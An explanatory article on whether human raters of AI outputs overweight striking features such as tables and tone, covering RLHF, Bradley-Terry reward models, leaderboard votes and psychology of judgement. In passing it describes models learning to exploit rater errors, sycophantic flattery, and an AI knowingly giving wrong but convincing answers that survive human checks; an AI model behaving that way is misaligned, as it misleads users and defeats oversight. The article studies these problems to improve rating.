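# Salience bias in human ratings of AI: whether raters overvalue striking answers, and how to find and correct it

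## How human ratings train and test AI, and what a bias toward the striking would be

Salience bias in human ratings of AI is a suspected tendency of people who judge AI outputs to give features that catch the eye or stir feeling more weight than their contribution to usefulness justifies. The bias would matter because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human preferences and compare finished models partly by human votes. If raters overvalue striking answers, training can make models more striking without making them more useful, and those models can rank higher as a result.

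A human rating is one person's score for one output, or one person's choice between two or more. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to back up the photos on a laptop, and a rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A is four plain sentences, and the last advises opening a few of the copied files to make sure they work. Answer B has headings, a table of storage services and a warm opening line, but it omits that advice.

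### From one choice to a trained model

Developers collect such choices because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good. Nathan Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, that people can usually recognize a better answer more easily than they can write a good one. In the most common format, the pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two outputs. On some interfaces, raters also grade how much better it is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work on Claude has no midpoint, so raters must choose a side. Developers then often reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. A rater who leaned slightly toward B because of its table therefore leaves the same record as one who thought A worthless. A win means only that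 the rater judged one answer better than the other, and both may have been wrong.

Some raters are paid workers and others are ordinary users. For paid work, the developer and a data company agree on detailed instructions, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 over about six weeks as small, and says the early batches are the most likely to be discarded. Users contribute when they choose between two chatbot replies, press a thumbs-up button, or pick one of several pictures from an image generator. Teams prefer to collect ratings on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, so they often go back to raters for several rounds. Any consistent bias among the raters can enter the data in each round.

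The next step turns many choices into a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate a new output. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests, turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 62 of 100 raters chose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.5. Most pairs have far fewer raters, so the reward model has to learn from whatever the winning answers across thousands of prompts have in common. If winning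 answers have headings more often than losing ones, the model can learn to score answers with headings higher.

The formula simplifies heavily by reducing each answer to a single number, so its result is the same whether 62% of people firmly prefer A or everyone wavers and picks A 62% of the time.

In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to produce outputs that score well with raters or a reward model. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the recorded choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantages of having a separate reward model. Developers can examine it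 by itself, and it can score any number of outputs that no person has seen.

The same survey explains why researchers wanted human feedback. Hand-designed rewards often favour behaviour that usually accompanies the real goal but has no value of its own, and a learning system will find and exploit the difference. Human judgement was meant to stay closer to the goal, but Kaufmann and colleagues also report the worry that a model may learn to exploit errors in that judgement. Salience bias would be one such error, and it would be easy to exploit because a model can add a table or a warm opening to almost any answer.

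### Votes as a public ranking

The best-known public use of pairwise comparison is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site reveals the names only after the vote and, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company research, discards any votes cast once the names are shown. It treats each vote as a match and fits a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to produce ratings like chess players' Elo scores. Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total. In an earlier post, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The company has an interest in that claim, though developers do quote its scores.

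Hiding the models' names stops a famous brand from influencing votes, but anything visible in the answer still can, and the gaps between leading models are small enough for that to matter. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. According to the digest, the list reflects users' subjective preference and does not test ability. Arena has developed "style control", a statistical adjustment meant to separate presentation from substance, according to EdUHK's *Which AI Model Wins*, a university library guide.

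### What people still rate in late 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human choices to train models. For mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically, against a known solution or by running tests, and reward the model for passing. Lambert's *Lecture 8* says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who can verify a solution must still decide whether to reward its style, consistency or length as well.

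Rubric-based rewards fall between rewards for checkable answers and rewards based purely on preference. The method spread after Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based methods rely on opaque rewards. The developer writes a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric. An LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person, marks the answer on each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. For the backup question, one criterion might be "tells the user to test the copy", which directs attention to something a hurried rater could miss. The reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

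*JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset for comparing rubrics with preferences, describes them as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. It also cites work that combines them. Some researchers train rubric-writing models on people's preferences, and others derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons during training. A bias in human choices could thus reach a model that no human rater scored directly.

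AI companies do not disclose how much human rating goes into their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, confirmed that the company still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with its products, synthetic data from its own models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but gives no figure for ratings. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human ratings, but the section is only three short paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence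 either way. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. Outsiders looking for a bias must therefore work mostly with older or separate datasets.

Testing, too, now combines human votes with many automated measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists results for some twenty benchmarks, including one from Code Arena, where people vote on web development. The company rated safety and tone automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Code Arena score of the five models, 1523 against 1588 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the highest score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, at 69.6% against 65.3%. Raters may have overvalued attractive web pages, or Terra may be better at long engineering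 tasks than at web pages, where looks are part of the job. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The bias as a formula

Write the score that people's choices imply for an answer as

r = u + b·s

where u is usefulness, s is salience and b is the excess weight. Usefulness means how well the output serves its user, by a standard that somebody fixed before looking at the ratings. Salience means how strongly a feature of the output draws attention when a person rates it. The feature will often be a surface feature, a property such as length, layout, tone or colour that can change while the substance stays the same. Salience bias is the weight that such a feature gets in ratings beyond what it adds to usefulness.

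The word "beyond" carries the definition. Clear layout helps readers: a person following the backup instructions step by step may make fewer mistakes with a numbered list. That benefit belongs to u. Suppose each unit of salience adds an amount c to usefulness, and call everything else that makes the answer useful v. Then u = v + c·s, and the score becomes

r = v + (c + b)·s

An analyst who finds that raters reward headings has measured the whole weight, c + b. If c accounts for all of it, the raters are right to like headings and there is no bias. If c is zero, the whole weight is bias. If raters give headings less credit than they deserve, b is negative. No number of ratings can show which of these is true, because ratings reveal only the sum, so someone has to measure usefulness separately.

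Now put numbers on the two backup answers. Let A be more useful by 0.5, let B be more striking by 1, and let b be 0.8. These values are invented for illustration. A's lead in the score is 0.5 - 0.8 × 1 = -0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(0.3)) ≈ 0.43

With b at zero, A's lead would be 0.5 and it would win 62% of comparisons. The bias changes the choice of 19 raters in every hundred, so A loses most comparisons even though it is more useful. The votes would split evenly at b = 0.5. When two answers are equally useful, only presentation affects the result, and at the original b the more striking one wins 69% of the time. Such pairs may be common. Lambert shows two ChatGPT replies he was asked to choose between, and their content is nearly the same.

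By the same arithmetic, the 24 points between first and seventh place on the leaderboard in November 2026 equal a lead of about 0.14 on the scale of r. If b were 0.8, the leader's answers would need to be more striking than the seventh-place model's by an average of only 0.17 to produce that gap with no advantage in usefulness. A bias much too small to notice in a single vote could therefore reorder the top of the table, though this calculation doesn't show that it did.

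The formula deliberately combines all sources of salience into a single weight, b. A fuller version would give length, layout and tone separate weights, which may differ between an expert and a novice, or between a poem and a tax question. Because b averages over these differences, it could be near zero even if one group of raters overvalues formatting and another marks answers down for it.

### Three moments of judgement

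A rating can go wrong at different times, and psychologists have studied a different error at each.

While reading, a rater may pay too much attention to what stands out. The table in answer B catches the eye, but no one sees that a sentence about testing the copy is missing. The relevant research is on the focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole thing give too much weight to the part they are attending to. Lambert mentions a similar finding, "prefix bias", in which the opening words of an answer disproportionately affect the choice.

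If the person spends forty minutes setting up the backup with the chatbot and rates the session afterwards, the rating relies on memory. The person may judge the whole session by one exasperating error message or a cheerful finish. The length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it later, a finding known as duration neglect.

At the third moment, a rater who chooses today implicitly predicts how things will go on the day the laptop fails, perhaps two years later, and the backup is needed. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of how a future event will make one feel, is relevant here. Immediate ratings are those given before the consequences of using the output are known, and hindsight ratings are those given after the consequences are known or someone has simulated them. Votes on Arena and most choices by paid workers are immediate ratings.

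These errors can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a checklist could help a reader notice the missing sentence without correcting a faulty memory of a long session.

### Errors that resemble salience bias

Raters also make random mistakes because they tire, misread, or press the wrong button. These errors push choices in both directions, and more ratings reduce their effect. With 100 votes on the backup answers, A's share would typically land within five percentage points of its long-run value, and with 10,000 votes, within half a point. But more votes from the same raters would not remove their bias, so A's share would still settle at 43% rather than 62%.

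Raters also sometimes reward sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what users already believe, or flattering them, at the expense of truth. This is a separate bias, because an agreeable answer can be as plain as "Yes, your plan is fine." Its appeal depends on the rater's beliefs, so a second rater with the opposite belief would mark the same answer down, whereas a bright table draws the eye of both. The two biases may therefore call for different precautions. Lambert credits John Schulman, a pioneer of RLHF, with the open question of whether the person who rates the answers should be someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. Using a different person could weaken the pull of agreement, but there is no obvious reason why it would make a table less eye-catching. Flattery can also be vivid, and then both biases affect the same rating.

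Salience bias is hardest to distinguish from a rater's inability to check an answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. They expect supervision to become harder as systems outgrow their supervisors' abilities. A rater in that position may attend to the right part of the answer and still misjudge it. In the backup example, the rater could have noticed the missing test, since anyone can understand why it matters. If the flaw were an obscure fault in an encryption setting, most raters would not recognize it even if they looked closely at the line.

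A rater who cannot judge the encryption setting may treat polish as a clue to competence. The ratings will then show a positive b, just as they would if polish had distracted a rater who could judge the setting. The formula measures the excess weight but not its cause, and the right fix depends on the cause. Pointing a distracted rater to the right line may be enough, but a rater who cannot evaluate that line needs an expert, a tool or a test of the backup itself.

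## Choosing the standard of usefulness that ratings are checked against

When raters favour the backup answer with a table, an analyst cannot tell from their votes alone how much of that favour the table deserves. Asking the raters again in a different way, for example by having them score each answer from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between the two, may not settle this. When psychologists tried the equivalent with gambles, the two ways of asking gave contradictory results.

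In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes an experiment he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, yet about 88% of the time they set a higher selling price on the second. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. Slovic's explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so people setting one focus more on the amounts they could win or lose, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds.

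The way the question was asked made one feature more salient, but we cannot tell from the responses whether the prices or the choices were wrong. Slovic does not treat the choices as the true preferences. Average winnings could serve as an outside standard, and by that standard the prices were wrong. But a player who hates losing 24 chips could reasonably reject that standard, so someone still has to decide what counts as value.

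### What people choose and how it turns out

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility" that economists had merged. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions, as inferred from their choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of living through the outcome, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

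Kahneman and colleagues measure experienced utility by adding up, over time, how good or bad each moment feels. An hour of steady frustration with a backup program therefore counts twice as much as half an hour of it.

A pairwise comparison records decision utility, and the score r that a reward model learns is an estimate of it. Treating r as a measure of usefulness assumes that people choose what will serve them. Kahneman and colleagues want researchers to test that assumption. They do not claim that only pleasure and pain matter, and they limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant criterion. For AI answers, experience is often a relevant criterion but an incomplete one. For example, backup instructions that produce a corrupt backup are bad even if the user's laptop never fails and the user never feels a loss.

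### Four candidate standards

The most direct standard is a measured task outcome. Researchers could give each answer about backing up photos to a group of users, wipe the test laptops a week later and count the photos each group recovers. An answer's presentation can bias a rating, but it can't bias this count. People differ in skill and luck, so the groups have to be large and the assignment random, and real consequences may take years to appear. A count also misses effects that nobody thought to record, such as a wasted afternoon. Trials of what people achieve with AI use this standard, but few developers could afford one for every kind of question.

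Hindsight ratings are easier to collect and can account for the wasted afternoon, because the user decides what mattered. Developers can also train on them. But they are still ratings, and they depend on memory and luck. Users will praise a reckless answer if the laptop happens to survive, and a person who followed answer A never finds out how answer B would have gone. Kahneman and colleagues, who found systematic errors in people's evaluations of past episodes, suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then calculating the total. For the backup, that would mean recording the minutes spent and the average level of annoyance.

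An expert who checks the content can catch a bad encryption setting before anyone loses a photo, but one who only skims may like the table as much as anyone. One precaution is to show experts the bare text. In the earlier formula, u = v + c·s, their ratings then measure v, the usefulness of the substance, but leave out c, the real help that presentation gives. An expert may find four terse sentences complete when a beginner cannot follow them, so a study that relies only on experts will tend to classify helpful layout as bias.

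The last candidate is the choice the person would make on reflection, with enough time and the relevant facts. It leaves the goals to the user, who may knowingly accept a slightly riskier backup in return for simpler steps. Nobody can observe this choice directly, and every attempt to approximate it means asking people again, with the same problem as the gamblers, whose prices contradicted their choices. There is some evidence that the conditions of asking matter. Slovic reports that higher stakes and clearer explanations failed to remove the contradiction, but that two teams removed it in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those markets made people's preferences consistent, but didn't necessarily make them serve people better.

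### Whether raters have a preference to distort

Talk of bias suggests that a rater has a true preference and that something has distorted it. Slovic doubts that such a preference always exists. In his view, research on choice suggests that people often construct a preference while they are answering the question. A rater may therefore have had no opinion about the backup answers before reading them, and the table may have helped form a preference for B more than it distorted one for A.

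Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In two datasets, they checked whether each rater gave similar material similar scores, counting a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 19.9% of similar pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, 35.7% were. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

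These examples make ratings look less consistent than they generally are. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical reply differently, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. But they had selected the 44 because the scores conflicted, so the result doesn't describe ratings in general. They also matched cases by prompt, reply and model, but not by the preceding conversation, and a different conversation could reasonably change the score of a reply such as "You're welcome!" The PluriHarms figure includes prompts that did differ in harm. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of ratings agreed to within 15 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

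Their most consequential finding is that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may come from how consistency is measured, because a rater who gives every prompt 100 can never be inconsistent. They say it is an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also accept that many judgements of clearly better and worse answers are stable.

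A small retest gives a better idea of how often people ordinarily change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judge them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. Leaving ties aside, people with a weak but steady preference who followed it four times in five would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

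Pooling many people's ratings can give a stable result even when their preferences are weak. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of about 0.97. But a bias that most raters share would appear in both halves, so this agreement doesn't rule one out.

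Experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose, suggest that preferences can be unsettled. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people which of two faces was more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the idea with AI answers. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Workers raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps.

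This is weaker evidence against preferences than it first appears. The page showed only one of the two answers, whereas professional rating tools often show both. Even so, 34.5% of the justifications matched the answer the person had originally chosen and 21% matched the substitute; most of the rest were too vague to place. Some people may also notice a swap and not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened when they looked at swapped photographs and faces, whether or not they mentioned a swap. Some of its comparisons rest on very few people (11 in one case), and results from pictures may not apply to text. Wu replies that unreported detection makes no difference to developers, because a rater who does not object leaves the same bad label. However, nobody swaps the choices in ordinary rating work, so 91% is not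 an error rate for training data. Wu's experiment gives more reason to distrust raters' explanations than their choices, and it did not test whether people would choose the same way again.

Bias remains a meaningful idea even if many preferences are unsettled, as the amnesic patient shows. He has no preference between his toasters, but one of them still hurts him. Similarly, suppose a rater with no firm view picks backup answer A 62% of the time when both answers are plain text, but 43% of the time once B has its table. If A's readers recover more photos than B's, and the table doesn't narrow that gap, then the table made the rater's choices worse. A researcher can establish this without knowing what the rater "really" wanted.

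Constructed preferences may help explain salience bias. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Zaller's account, in which people asked for an opinion draw on whatever considerations are salient at that moment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences about its behaviour. If preferences form this way, an eye-catching feature is most likely to influence a rater who has not yet made up their mind. Judging by outcomes works for photos because someone can count them, but for some requests there is little to count apart from whether people like the result.

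### When the striking quality is the point

Users often want delight and beauty, and an analyst who defines usefulness as correctness will record all of their enjoyment as bias. Experienced utility supports this objection because it includes the pleasure of reading a lively answer. Style can matter even in technical work. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared coding answers on clarity, tone, mental effort and fit with a described user's way of working, and were explicitly told not to judge correctness. The study is small, but two programs that both run can differ in these ways.

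Kahneman and colleagues deny that their findings support paternalism. They think people should be left to choose for themselves because freedom is valuable and those with coercive power may abuse it, and that these are better reasons than the assumption that people always know what is good for them. A developer who labels users' taste a bias and trains it away is choosing for them. One safeguard is to ask people what they want before they see any answers, as PRISM did, and compare their choices with their stated priorities.

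A bedtime story, like the poems that Lambert asks his students to compare, has no right answer, so vivid images and bouncing rhymes are mostly part of what makes it useful. Salience bias is still possible. A parent rating stories at noon may pick the one with a dragon and a cliffhanger, then find that it keeps the child awake at bedtime. An editor could check that the vocabulary suits a four-year-old, but the best standard is probably the family's judgment after a few nights, including whether the child asks for the story again.

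Suppose a user who earned 50,000 asks how much tax they owe, and the law taxes income above 10,000 at 20%. Answer A gives the correct tax, 8,000, in one line. Answer B has a colourful table and a reassuring tone, but it applies the 20% to the whole income and gives 10,000. The user's own verdict would be a poor standard here, because someone who relied on B may overpay by 2,000, never find out and remember a pleasant session. An expert or a calculator should check the total first. Raters should give credit for layout only when comparing answers with the correct total, where a table of steps may help the user notice a mistyped income.

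The same weight in the ratings can therefore reflect different amounts of bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters give vividness a weight of 0.8 in both tasks, and that its true contribution, c, is 0.7 for stories and 0.1 for tax. The bias is then 0.1 for stories and 0.7 for tax. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of each would report an average bias of 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from the weight in both tasks would leave it 0.3 too high for tax answers and 0.3 too low for stories.

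## Wording the question and presenting the answers

After settling on a standard of usefulness, a team still has to decide what to ask its raters and what to show them. Both decisions direct the raters' attention, which can distort their judgment. People overweight whatever they are attending to, an effect called the focusing illusion. Its best-known demonstration is a study of whether people are happier in California.

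### The California study

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students, chosen at random, rated their own life satisfaction from -5 to +5. Others predicted how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at another of the four universities. Everyone also rated eleven aspects of that life, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather.

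Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, with a gap of 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. But Midwesterners predicted that someone like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. These errors are modest, about three-tenths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

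The students were broadly right about how satisfied people were with their climate. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied than Midwesterners. Californian students predicted a gap of 2.45, and Midwestern students predicted 3.12, somewhat too high. Their larger mistake was about how much climate adds to life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman explain that people imagining another region think about what sets it apart, while people rating their own lives think about things more central to them.

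Two other results fit this explanation. Students rated climate as slightly more important when describing someone in the other region (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). California's predicted advantage also disappeared once the analysis controlled for predicted satisfaction with the climate, or with cultural opportunities. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who assumed that Californians were happy may have rated their satisfaction with the weather generously for that reason.

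One attempt to direct attention failed. The researchers told half the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and the other half that it was about the well-being of students across the country. Mentioning climate did not change how important students considered it, and it did not seem to make them think about the weather when they rated their own lives.

A simpler explanation for the equal satisfaction, published on the economics website Econlib (2010), is that pleasant places cost more to live in. High rents could leave Californians no happier overall even if the weather matters as much as the students thought. The survey provides some evidence against this, since the Californian students were no less satisfied with their finances. But undergraduates may be less affected by housing costs than workers are, and something else, such as traffic, could offset the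 weather. Even if the economic explanation is right, the students' predictions were wrong, because they counted the weather and missed whatever offset it. The instructions may have contributed to that by encouraging students not to dwell on practical facts such as out-of-state fees.

### Attempts to repeat the effect

The California study appears to have no direct replication, but researchers have tested a related claim about the order of questions. Schkade and Kahneman cite an experiment that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. *Would you be happier if you were richer?* (Kahneman et al., 2006), which applies the focusing illusion to beliefs about income, gives the lower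 figure as -0.012, according to an excerpt on Econlib. On either figure, asking about dating first seemed to make it dominate students' view of their lives.

A much larger test of a similar effect did not reproduce it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated an experiment in which 100 people had rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with life as a whole. In the original, the two ratings correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. With 7,460 people, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.44, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a critical blog post from Replication Index, pools the earlier experiments and finds clear signs that failures went unpublished. After correcting for this, it estimates that question order has almost no effect.

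These results and the failed climate prompt suggest that bringing a topic to mind just before a general question has little effect on the answer. A rating form that asks about layout first may therefore be less risky than the dating experiment implies. The California predictions did not depend on question order, so the failed replication does not refute them, but they come from a single survey.

Familiarity may reduce the error. Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good. The second group had seen some of a paraplegic's ordinary days as well as the disability, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

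### When a rater has to imagine the result

A rater choosing between the two backup answers is in much the same position as a student imagining life in California, because the rater has to imagine a benefit that comes only when the laptop fails. The rater can see the table on the screen but not the corrupt copy that nobody tested. Raters have less to imagine when they can check two tax answers with a calculator, or run two programs, and see which one works. They may still skip the check and choose the more attractive answer, which is a different mistake.

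The comparison with California is loose because the students knew only a few facts about the lives they were judging, whereas a rater has both answers in full and can reread them. The focusing illusion is therefore a reason to suspect bias in ratings of advice whose results come later, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that bias. Where answers are easy to check, a developer can give raters tools for checking them, such as a calculator, a way to run code or a spare laptop. Raters who have restored a lost photo library may also judge backup advice better than people who have only read about doing so.

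### Seeing two answers together or one at a time

The psychologist Christopher Hsee distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. In one of his experiments, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another.

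Another of Hsee's results has replicated well. People who imagined receiving an expensive $45 scarf thought the giver was more generous than people who imagined receiving a cheap $55 coat did. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,646 people and prices adjusted for inflation, the scarf giver scored 5.50 for generosity and the coat giver 4.61, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person saw only one gift, so the replication did not test whether the effect disappears when people see both.

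Showing one answer at a time therefore doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. A rater who sees only backup answer B may give it a high score for being a tidy example of its kind and miss that it doesn't advise testing the copy. The omission is easier to notice next to answer A, which includes that advice.

But comparing answers side by side also makes a table in one of them stand out. People who compare options this way tend to overestimate how much the differences will matter when they later live with only one, which Hsee and Jiao Zhang call distinction bias. Most chatbot users see only one answer. A rater may choose between two answers because one has five headings and the other three, but a user who saw either answer alone wouldn't notice that difference.

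Whether a side-by-side view helps depends on which of these effects is larger. In the earlier invented case, A is more useful by 0.5 and B is more striking by 1. Suppose that raters who see the answers separately notice only a fifth of A's advantage and give the table an excess weight of 0.3. A then trails by 0.2, because 0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2. Suppose also that raters notice the whole advantage when they see the answers side by side. If the table's excess weight rises only to 0.4, A leads by 0.1, but if it rises to 0.8, A trails by 0.3.

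### Scores and pairwise choices for language models

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats for rating answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. In about 60% of 500 comparisons, the scores gave a different result from the direct choice.

That figure overstates how much the methods contradicted each other. In 45% of the comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. That is about a third of the comparisons in which both gave a winner, but ordinary disagreement among raters could account for much of it. In a separate check of the pairwise choices, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one side said "equal".

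The study doesn't establish whether scoring answers or comparing them in pairs favours striking answers. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. In one example, however, people comparing a pair chose the denser answer and found the other dull, while those giving scores marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Length didn't explain the choices, as the winning and losing answers were about equally long on average.

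Bansal and colleagues also found that a test can favour a model trained in the same format as the test. They trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human raters then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model. When raters chose the better of two answers, the reward model trained on pairwise choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When raters gave scores instead, the improvements were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with pairwise choices could therefore see an advantage that another test format would not show.

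LLM judges provide more direct evidence on surface features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They told it not to change any facts, even to correct errors. Four open-weight models acting as judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

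A method that gives nearly every answer the same score would also resist such changes, but would be useless. To test for this, the researchers wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs, so that they had answers of known quality. When two answers followed all the rules, separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judgments were tied in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare a tie. When one answer broke the rules, both methods usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judgments, especially when that answer broke only one or two of the three rules, but hardly affected the scores.

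This is good evidence that the format matters for these judges when the criterion is clear, but weaker evidence about people or open-ended questions. In the first experiment, nobody had measured whether the confident rewrite was also easier to use, so some of the 35% may have been reasonable changes of mind. People may also be more willing than these judges to declare a tie. In Bansal and colleagues' data, human raters called 31% of pairs equal, though those pairs were not matched for quality. If pressure to pick a winner is part of the problem, human raters with a tie option may be less affected.

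### Does vivid presentation persuade people?

Experiments have not consistently shown that vivid information sways people more than dull information. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid messages changed people's judgments more than plain ones. In 2016, Blondé and Girandola still called the effects "elusive" in the title of their meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies.

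Taylor and Thompson distinguished vividness from salience, which depends on what else is competing for attention. A volunteer who receives a single plain message in a laboratory will probably read it anyway, so making it vivid can add little attention. Vividness is more likely to matter when vivid and plain material appear together, as they do in a pairwise comparison. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that style influenced pairwise judgments more than separate scores, although their judges were machines.

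Persuasion is also different from preference. A reader may enjoy a lively explanation of backups and vote for it without finding it any more convincing than a plain one. The disappointing results on persuasion therefore do not show that raters ignore lively writing. But colourful writing alone does not give a developer enough reason to assume a large bias.

### One overall question or several

A single question, such as "Which answer is better?", lets raters weigh everything but doesn't show how they did it. Separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity can make raters look for the missing advice, and they show the developer which quality decided the vote. The failed replication on question order suggests that asking the separate questions first is unlikely to distort the overall verdict much, though it was about life satisfaction, not AI answers.

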